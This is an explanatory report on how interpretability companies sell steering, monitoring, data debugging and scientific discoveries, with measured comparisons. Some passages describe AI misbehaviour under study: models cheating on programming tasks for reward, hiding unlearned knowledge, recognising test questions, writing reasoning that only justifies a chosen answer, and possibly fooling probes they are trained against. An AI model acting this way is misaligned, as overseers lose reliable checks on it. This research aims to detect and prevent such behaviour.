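In these cases, transcripts and web records were enough to answer the practical questions of why a model scored badly, what a group of agents did, and who had probably run them. This is only weak evidence that internal methods could not have helped, because Transluce did not have the weights of the models involved. It could use Monitor on Llama because Meta had released the weights. When Transluce launched, a reader asked how its tools would work on closed models like GPT-4o, and much of its later work has relied on evidence that outsiders can get without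 the weights.

The web records were much less useful for explaining why the agents acted as they did. Cable and colleagues could not tell what the odd state numbers were for without the agents' written reasoning. Even that reasoning might not explain the agents' actions, because a model may write it to justify an answer it has already chosen. Steinhardt wants an oversight assistant to determine, among other things, whether a model's written reasoning does this or leads to its answer.

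Steinhardt therefore plans to keep the internal methods as tools that the assistant's programs can use. A program could read the subject model's activations, replace them or steer with them, just as it could change a prompt. The founders' letter described one case this might catch, in which a model's features related to deception are active although nothing deceptive appears in its answer. Transluce has also continued to hire for this work, and its *Research Engineer* advertisement, for a position in "scalable interpretability", offers $250,000 to $500,000 a year.

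Research at Anthropic supports keeping both kinds of evidence. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous facts about cybersecurity. They used neurons to study how the training had lowered the models' scores on questions about those facts, and found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

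## Selling control over language models, 2024 to 2026

Unlike Transluce, which publishes its tools, companies that sell interpretability for language models need paying customers. They make roughly the same claim, that a customer who can use a model's internals will control it better, or more cheaply, than one who relies on prompts, finetuning or a second language model that checks the first one's output. The claim covers four services: steering a model's behavior, monitoring it in use, debugging it, and certifying what its answers are based on.

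Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, told Sequoia Capital that prompting and finetuning can have unpredictable side effects. In one experiment, researchers finetuned a model on insecure code, and it began to praise Hitler. Goodfire also cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's testers had noticed before the release that something felt "off", but they had no good way to find the cause.

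These examples show that the ordinary methods have faults, but not that looking inside the model would have fixed them. Finding out requires comparing each service with the cheapest method that does the same job.

### Steering compared with a prompt

Goodfire's Ember platform let customers steer models with sparse autoencoder features. Suppose a customer wants a model to bring baseball into its answers. In the version of feature steering that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe, the software converts the activations x at one layer into feature strengths, finds the baseball feature, and replaces its current strength z with a chosen value α. The next layer then receives

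x + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. A high α makes the model talk about baseball, and an α of zero removes the feature. Because a customer who can suppress a harmful feature could also amplify it, Goodfire removed features for dangerous, explicit and malicious content before it released Ember. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, it also filtered what customers sent to the models and what came back.

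The cheap alternative is to write "always mention baseball" in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

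score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball" endlessly. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept using one set of instructions and tested it on another.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| A prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, finetuning that alters activations | 0.741 |
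| LoRA, finetuning that alters weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering direction learned from labeled examples | 0.543 |
| The difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

Prompting also scored higher on the larger model (1.07) than on the smaller one (about 0.7), while autoencoder steering hardly changed. Steering may therefore trail prompting by even more on the much larger models that most businesses use.

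Wu and colleagues blamed part of the poor result on the features' labels, which came from Neuronpedia and often described single words instead of broader ideas. To test this explanation, Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompts. However, customers usually need a feature for a particular behavior, and this procedure only provides features that happen to match a tag clearly. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in products.

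Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs looked at what a prompt does to a model's activations. It changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while most steering methods push equally hard everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, therefore trained a small formula to set the strength for each token:

strength = α × max(0, w·x + b)

The weights w and the number b are learned from answers in which a prompt worked. The best versions compared favorably with prompting on AxBench and seemed to close the gap, though AxBench measures few side effects.

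In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the Nokia method and 22 others on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). On both Gemma models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method without also doing more damage elsewhere. One version of the Nokia method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger model, but the normalized side-effect measures fell by an average of 0.12. When the instructions were in other languages, the answers usually still expressed the concept, but they became less fluent and less relevant.

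Steering does have an adjustable strength, unlike a prompt, and it can produce stronger effects if a customer accepts the damage. It may also suit a narrow prohibition. In December 2024 Tilde, another company in the field, published a case study by Adam Karvonen and three colleagues on stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact codes for searching text) in its programs. According to Wu and colleagues, the case study reported that no other method it compared beat sparse autoencoders on both control and preserved ability. The study covered only one task, and Tilde published the result itself.

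### Monitoring at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company with more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before the messages reached outside model providers. The filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message, and it had to work in both Japanese and English. The team also couldn't train it on real customers' data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the filter they built together:

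1. A "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message. It does not write the answer.
2. A sparse autoencoder converts its activations at a middle layer into the strengths of 32,768 features.
3. A probe made of many decision trees labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

The team trained the probe on artificial messages and tested it on real ones. They report its accuracy as an F1 score:

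F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged items that are personal data, and R is the share of the personal data that the filter finds. The probe scored 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when the team prompted it to find the personal data. Llama's activations evidently contained information that was missing from its answers.

Larger models were much better judges, but expensive. Goodfire calculated that the probe cost a tenth as much as a judge using OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and one five-hundredth as much as one using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. The company's marketing page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the lower end of the savings as 15 times instead of 10.

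The team also tested a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge by finetuning DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same artificial data. DeBERTa found as many items as the probe when the boundaries had to be exactly right, and more when it only had to cover half of each item. Goodfire acknowledges that finetuning is the better choice in some situations, but argues that a company can add another probe to the same sidecar at almost no extra cost and without disturbing those already in use.

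Whether this saves money depends on how many rules the company has to check. If running Llama costs as much as running 20 small classifiers, for example, probes save money only when they replace more than 20 classifiers. Rakuten's filter looked for four kinds of data, which one finetuned model could handle. A business that already runs its own open-weight model would have a stronger reason to use probes, because it computes the activations anyway.

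It is also unclear how much the autoencoder contributed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could match autoencoder probes on several tasks where the autoencoder probes had looked promising. Goodfire was surprised to find that its autoencoder probes lost less accuracy than ordinary probes when moved from artificial to real messages. They also worked better with Japanese and with mislabeled training data, but had no advantage on English alone. Goodfire suggests that its results may differ from the earlier ones because the difference between its training data and the real data was unusually large. Other researchers can't check this because Rakuten's messages are private.

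The broader case for probes does not depend on autoencoders. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in a passage, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary probe scored 0.940 and a prompted language model 0.929. The task was fairly easy, since a program that only counted words scored 0.914. But if the activations are already available, the probe needs far less compute than the language model.

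### Debugging Olmo's training data

Developers often finish a language model with preference training. They show it two answers to the same prompt and adjust its weights to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, nobody knows everything the model will learn from them. Researchers can study the effects closely in the Olmo models because the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the preference pairs, the training recipes and copies of the models before and after each stage.

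Goodfire first studied OLMo 2 7B. Preference training had made this model answer some harmful requests that it used to refuse, but only when the request came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri looked for the cause:

1. They collected 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and answered afterwards.
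2. For each prompt, they fed both responses to the earlier model and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average of these differences gave them a direction for the unwanted behavior.
3. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely each difference pointed in the direction of the unwanted behavior.

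The top entries on the list were crude or explicit requests where the "preferred" answer complied and the "rejected" one refused. The researchers then changed the data, repeated the preference training and measured how often the new model gave harmful answers to 120 other prompts.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
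| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data written by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt performance in mathematics or instruction following, but swapping the answers slightly reduced the mathematics score. Because the team retrained the model, the results show that these pairs caused much of the behavior.

Ranking the pairs with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients (how each example would change the weights) and $500 for a language-model judge. When the team removed 30,000 pairs, using the probe also reduced harmful answers more than using either alternative, but the alternatives did better when the team removed only a few pairs.

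The $30 does not include building the probe. To find suitable prompts, the team started with 8,000 candidates and generated 100 answers to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. GPT-5 Mini scored all of the roughly 3.2 million answers. At the rate paid for ranking the training pairs, the scoring would have cost around $2,000. A smaller search might have been enough, but fixing a single bug would probably still cost a customer more than $30.

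### Predicting what a model will learn

That method requires a developer to notice the bad behavior first. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it before preference training. They passed about 260,000 pairs from Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, through a model and its sparse autoencoder, then grouped related features and checked which groups were more active in the preferred answers. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the overall behavior changes that a Llama model later learned (R² of 0.9), and 58% of the variation in changes that appeared only with certain kinds of prompt.

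One prediction was that the model's safeguards would weaken, and tests after training confirmed it. *Where do LLM values come from*, a separate study of Olmo 3 7B, also found that preference training made the model less safe. The prediction method also found problems that few people would think to test for. The model had learned to invent web links when asked about sensitive subjects, to praise nonsensical physics theories, and to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

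Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents this as a feature of Silico, its platform for designing models. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the same data would have to guess what the trained model will learn, whereas its own method can measure it. That is plausible, but the announcement does not report how well a language model would have guessed. Asking one to look for preferred answers that comply with harmful requests would probably have turned up many of the same examples.

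To fix the safeguards, the most reliable of the methods the researchers tried was reward shaping, which changes the score that training tries to increase:

new reward = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An answer full of emojis (s = 1) might earn 3.0 partly because of them, while a plain answer (s = 0) earns 2.5. A λ of 1 lowers the first reward to 2.0, so the model learns to prefer the plain answer. A negative λ rewards the concept instead. On models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the improvement in general ability. Reward shaping can also train a model against a reading of its own activations, a practice safety researchers disagree about.

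Narrower problems were harder to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four of them: the invented links, the flattery about physics, the strange fish stories, and a tendency to recognize which test a question came from. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial. The model still learned to write more fish stories after they were removed from the preference data, possibly because an earlier training stage had included a larger collection of them. Penalizing one habit often affected related ones. For example, trying to reduce bold text could also reduce tables and emojis.

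*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar pattern in an earlier stage of Olmo 3's training. Many broad behaviors came back even when the researchers trained on only a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. Their best guess is that any such data puts the model into the role of an assistant, and the behaviors come with the role. Refusal was the main exception, and filtering worked much better on it. Goodfire's clearest success may therefore involve a behavior that is unusually easy to debug.

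The likely buyers of the service are companies that train or finetune their own models. Leon Bergen, one of the lead researchers, told Ai2 that the team could change one component of Olmo's training and compare the result with the official model. A business that rents a closed model can't do this because it has neither the training data nor the earlier versions of the model.

### Models built to be interpretable

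Julius Adebayo, the chief executive of Guide Labs, led the 2018 study that proposed sanity checks for saliency maps. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he argues that attempts to reverse engineer finished models have produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. Guide Labs therefore trains models to use concepts that people can read, so that a customer or auditor can see what an answer drew on.

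Its main example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that it released in February 2026. Just before the model predicts a token, it rewrites its last list of activations as a sum:

h = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Guide Labs used software to tag the training text with about 33,000 known concepts. The model learned roughly 100,000 more without labels. The final step in computing a token's score is linear, so the score splits exactly into a contribution from each concept. If the concept "genetics" adds 2 points to the score for the word "gene", removing that concept lowers the score by 2.

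According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the concepts supply over 84% of the contributions to the model's predictions, and removing the remainder has little effect on several tests. That 84% includes both labeled concepts and ones the model discovered, which people still have to interpret. The exact breakdown also applies only to the last step. For Claude's false citation, it might have shown that the concept "AI research papers" contributed to the answer, but not why earlier layers treated Karpathy as the author.

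In December 2025, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo wrote in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that Guide Labs had built such a model "without sacrificing performance". By June 2026, the company instead reported a small loss. It had trained models of many sizes with and without the concepts, and those with concepts were slightly worse at predicting text, by about the same amount at every size. If the gap stays constant in much larger models, where interpretability matters most, making them interpretable would worsen their predictions only slightly, but the company has tested this only up to 8 billion weights.

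A customer choosing a model would see a larger difference. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives average scores on seven standard tests:

| Model | Training computation, relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | About 2 times | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 times | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 times | 61.8 |
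| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 times | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 times | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | About 16 times | 60.0 |

Guide Labs says Steerling is within about 10% of the other models on average. That is roughly right for their combined average of 57.8, but Steerling scores 23% below OLMo 2 7B, which anyone can download. Much of this gap may come from Steerling's smaller training budget rather than its design, but customers get the lower score either way. All the models in the table are far behind the best commercial ones.

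Guide Labs also offers to use the concepts to repair models. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes finding the concepts and training documents behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and then suppressing those concepts. This is a form of steering, so a buyer should ask for the same comparison with a prompt and tests for side effects. For certification, an auditor would also have to check that the concept labels are accurate and that suppressing a concept removes the behavior in unfamiliar situations. US bank guidance does not yet cover generative AI, so banks have no rule under which such a certificate would count.

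### Which advantages have been measured

The commercial evidence is strongest for monitoring. A probe can match a large language-model judge at a small fraction of the cost, and Rakuten has adopted one. The argument that a probe is better than a small finetuned classifier still rests on flexibility rather than measured results. Goodfire supplied the figures for both monitoring and debugging, but the Olmo data is public, so a skeptical buyer can repeat the debugging experiments. Those experiments give more support for paying for help with a serious fault in a large dataset, especially one involving refusals, than for a general ability to choose what a model learns.

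The independent comparisons favor prompting for general steering, and a prompt costs almost nothing. The evidence for certification comes mostly from Guide Labs' own account of its model. The company has measured how much of each prediction passes through the model's concepts, but it has not yet shown that an auditor who reads those concepts would catch faults that ordinary testing misses.

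## Selling discoveries from scientific models, 2025 to 2026

Interpretability companies also try to sell scientific discoveries. A model trained on DNA or blood tests may have learned something that no scientist knows, and someone who can read its internals might be able to extract it. In February 2026 Goodfire announced a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, of Alzheimer's disease. It called this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse engineering a foundation model (a large model that people adapt to many tasks).

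A result should meet three conditions before a customer pays for it as a discovery:

- Specialists did not already know it.
- It holds for data the model did not learn from.
- Simpler statistics on the same data would have missed it.

A result that fails only the third condition may still be true and useful, but an ordinary data analyst could have found it for less money.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

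Goodfire's proof of concept is a chess study that Tom McGrath co-wrote, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, for ideas that human players lack. AlphaZero had become stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games.

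AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it chose (z⁺) with those along a worse one (z⁻), and looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the plan. The researchers preferred directions that involved few neurons. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

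1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. If AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the better reconstruction, they dropped the concept. This removed another 27.1%.

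Fewer than 2% of candidate concepts passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
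| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness, but not to do so in preparation for this kind of sacrifice.

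The concepts seem partly new, and the players applied them to unfamiliar positions. But there was no comparison group, so the players may have just learned to expect strange moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept because so few players took part. They also did not test the obvious simpler method of studying AlphaZero's games without looking at its activations, although players had already learned from the program that way.

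### Known biology in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes how Arc and its collaborators trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired "letters" of DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word, without labels marking the genes.

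Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. *Interpreting Evo 2* reports features for protein-coding DNA, its boundaries with the stretches that cells cut out, and common shapes within proteins. Another feature responded to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

Biologists already knew about all of these. This was likely because the researchers checked features by measuring how well they matched existing labels on genomes, and a feature for something unknown to science would have had no label to match. The work is still good evidence that Evo 2 learned real biology from unlabeled DNA. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found the autoencoder's features easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 comparisons.

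Some features also worked on data outside the training set. The Evo 2 team used them to mark genes in the woolly mammoth genome. The prophage feature was less reliable. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes and produced mostly noise in others. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

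| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad, an existing detection tool | About 0.79 |
| Small classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a model with 110 million weights | 0.658 |
| Evo 2's prophage feature | 0.636 |

The best existing tools look for similarity to known viral genes, so a feature that doesn't need a list of such genes could still help with unfamiliar viruses. The LAMBDA team came closer to a discovery. It reviewed by hand 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but that were missing from the list of verified prophages, and judged 22 to be likely viruses. Those candidates came from the models' predictions, not from an explanation of the models' internals.

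Goodfire's *Evee explaining genetic variants* describes a probe the company has since trained on Evo 2's activations to predict which genetic variants cause disease. The company offers free predictions for 4.2 million variants, according to Goodfire's *Life Sciences*. These could help a laboratory decide which variants to study first, but each still needs to be confirmed. Goodfire's February 2026 announcement also named the Mayo Clinic as a partner in its scientific work, but reported no finding from that partnership.

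### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Prima Mente, an AI company that studies brain diseases, built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, and trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data. Each token represents either one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a chemical mark that helps control which genes are active. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The length of these fragments depends partly on how the cell packed its DNA and how the cell died.

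To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations. It used blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis. The patients and the healthy participants were similar in age and sex. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company worked out what the classifier relied on:

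1. Probes could accurately read both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer. They recovered less about where in the genome a fragment came from.
2. A sparse autoencoder split the same activations into features. Nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
3. Goodfire then set Pleiades aside and calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements.
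4. It resampled the 81 people 100 times, kept the 11 measurements that it selected in at least 90% of the samples, and combined them in a logistic regression, a standard statistical model.

Goodfire tested the result on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA. It used the same procedure to build classifiers from two kinds of measurement that other researchers had proposed. Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so random guessing would score 0.5.

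| Measurements used | Score on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the test group was small. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person, and a score of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 pairs correctly. Each patient would appear in 13 pairs, so one unusual patient could move the score by as much as 0.08. Fragment length probably carries some information about the disease, but 25 people are too few to show how much, or to establish that it is better than methylation.

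The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general. It could still be detecting differences in how researchers collected or processed the samples. Its success on a second group makes this less likely, but Goodfire acknowledges that it has not ruled out such confounders or shown a biological cause.

Goodfire seems to have been early in applying a known kind of measurement to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumors, and *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a 2025 review, discussed fragment patterns as possible biomarkers for diseases of aging, including neurodegenerative ones. But *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection* (2026), a study of 1,576 people, described the approach as largely unexplored outside cancer.

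The best outside support comes from a much larger project. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in an analysis of 645 older people. This finding makes the general idea more credible, but the project did not test Goodfire's 11 measurements. Goodfire says larger tests of its own result are under way.

The same project weakens the case that reverse engineering a model was necessary, because its researchers sequenced the fragments and analyzed their sizes and other properties directly. Anyone with Prima Mente's data who thought to include fragment length could also have built Goodfire's final classifier without Pleiades. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, so interpretability gave it a reason to look at other signals. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which is more accurate than calling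 it a major finding.

### Leap Labs and patterns in small datasets

Leap Laboratories, the startup that received early charitable grants for interpretability, first planned to build what it called a universal interpretability engine. By June 2025 it was offering an automated system for science. According to *The Discovery Engine*, the system needs only hundreds of samples. It trains a new model on the customer's data, then searches for combinations of conditions that predict an unusual result.

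Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine*, compared the system with models from five published studies.

| Subject | Measure | Published model | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 |
| Climate beliefs | Share of variation predicted | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Ozone levels | Share of variation predicted | 0.535 | 0.653 |
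| Strength of concrete | Typical error (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |

The system did at least slightly better in every study. The concrete result is so much better that it may reflect a difference in how the two teams prepared or divided the data. The patterns matter more than the better predictions, which are not themselves discoveries.

The concrete and ozone patterns agreed with established science. The most interesting pattern involved two substances in the blood, AST and ALP. People with ALP between 50 and 66 units per liter were less likely than average to have hepatitis C, but if their AST was also high, they were much more likely to have it. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest this could be an unknown interaction. SHAP scores for the two substances could easily hide it, as they did for income and debt in the loan example. But a doctor who suspected an interaction could check for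 it with a simple table.

Leap has not shown that this pattern holds for new patients. The team reports how unlikely each pattern would be by chance, but a program that searches many combinations will find some striking patterns by luck. If it checked 10,000 combinations with no real effect, about 10 would pass a test with a 1-in-1,000 false positive rate. Leap Labs' *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends sensible precautions, such as repeating an analysis on different parts of the data and trying it first on artificial data with a known answer. Checking the pattern in a second group of patients would be a stronger test.

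### Why scientific customers might pay

Users can direct chatbots with written instructions, an easier alternative to interpretability methods. Evo 2 takes in and outputs only DNA, so a biologist cannot ask it to explain a prediction or tell it in English to design a different protein. Goodfire has tried steering the model toward particular protein structures, but describes the results as early.

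A company developing a medical test also needs to know which signals to check. Prima Mente wanted to validate biomarkers in the laboratory and move toward approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and its model might have been using any of a huge number of signals, according to Goodfire. If each laboratory check cost $50,000 and 1 candidate in 100 were real, finding a real one would cost $5 million on average. If interpretability raised the proportion to 1 in 20, the cost would fall to $1 million, so the company could pay a large fee for the interpretability work and still save money. The company would have little reason to care whether a statistician could have produced the same list, unless the statistician charged less.

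Interpretability may also be worth buying when it finds nothing new. It can show that a classifier is detecting how a hospital stored its blood samples rather than a disease, and learning this before a clinical trial is much cheaper than learning it afterward. The classifier in the LIME experiment had the same kind of fault, since it identified wolves by the snow behind them.

Drug companies have a harder problem than makers of diagnostic tests, because a drug usually has to act on something that causes a disease or makes it worse, while a test can use any sign that reliably accompanies the disease. The length of DNA fragments in the blood, for example, may help identify people with Alzheimer's, but it is only an indirect clue about what to treat. Prima Mente also hopes to design treatments and is building another model to look for drug targets, according to the trade publication GEN.

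## The dispute over using interpretability in training, 2026

A company that pays for interpretability usually wants its model to behave better now. If a probe can detect invented facts, the obvious use is to train the model until the probe stops finding them. A safety researcher may want to keep the same probe out of training so that it can serve as a check afterward. Developers hold back test data for a similar reason, since a model's score on questions it trained on is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. If a probe kept out of training finds nothing wrong afterward, the problem may well be gone, but if the developer trained the model against the probe, the same result could mean that the probe has stopped working.

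### Intentional design

On February 5, 2026, the day Goodfire announced its $150 million round, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explained the company's plans in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He described current practice as guess and check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants to find out what each example would teach the model and choose which lessons it learns.

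His illustration is a text in which someone does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves a model's mathematics, but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire calculates a score for every feature in a sparse autoencoder:

score = average over tokens of a × (d · g)

Here a is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how changing the activations would affect the model's error. Training on the text would most change the features with large scores. Because each feature has a description, a language model following written principles could accept the mathematics and reject the pirate talk.

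Preventing the model from learning an unwanted habit is the hard part. McGrath reports that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the habit in some other way. He calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. The alternative is to change the training so that it no longer encourages the habit.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath gave the example of inoculation prompting. Suppose a model can earn rewards by cheating on programming tasks. If its instructions forbid cheating, it may learn to ignore instructions in general. If they temporarily allow cheating, cheating is consistent with following instructions, so the model has less to learn from being rewarded for it. The developer removes the permission after training.

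Bhalla and colleagues tested this and three other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They added a trait such as overconfidence or excessive formality to about 5% of the training prompts, then tried to stop the model from learning it. Inoculation prompting, steering during training and changing the reward all reduced the traits fairly consistently. Filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits. Only some of these methods use a model's internals. Inoculation prompting does not, so a customer could try it without paying for interpretability.

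### Using probes as the reward

Goodfire's main experiment, described in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), aimed to make Google's Gemma 3 12B invent fewer facts. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The researchers estimated that checking responses with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, whereas using probes cost about $3,800.

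The team first trained the probes on examples that Gemini had checked. The procedure then worked as follows:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as law and biology. One probe located the factual claims, and a second estimated whether each claim was false.
2. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma chose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and wrote a suitable response.
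3. A third probe scored retractions, and a fourth scored corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the response was.
4. Training adjusted Gemma's weights to increase the reward.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the response, not those of the model in training, and no gradients passed through the probes. The trained model could therefore affect its reward only through the text it wrote. To fool the probes, it would have had to find wording that misled the original model, which is harder than changing its own activations. The team also penalized the model for drifting far from the original, a common precaution.

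Goodfire advertised a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but that result depends on running the probes after training as well as during it. For each flagged claim, the full system writes 32 possible responses, uses the probes to pick the best one and inserts it into the answer.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model with the best of 32 corrections inserted | 58% |
| Trained model with corrections kept separate from the answer | 31% |
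| Original model with probes and inserted corrections | About the same as the previous row |
| Trained model alone | 10% |

Inserting corrections accounted for 35 of the 58 percentage points, apparently because seeing a correction made the model more careful in the rest of its answer. The corrections themselves contributed another 13 points. A customer could have achieved roughly half of the reduction with the original model, without training it on the probes' scores. The disputed training therefore matters less to the headline result than it first seems, though it did improve the corrections.

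Measured side effects were small. The trained model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other tests changed by at most one point. It averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, down from 63.6, so it had not simply become more evasive. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. Inserted corrections had a larger effect, reducing the number of claims to 59.1, and a long series of them occasionally made the text incoherent. Gemini had also supplied the training labels, so it was not an independent judge, although the team checked many of its judgments by hand.

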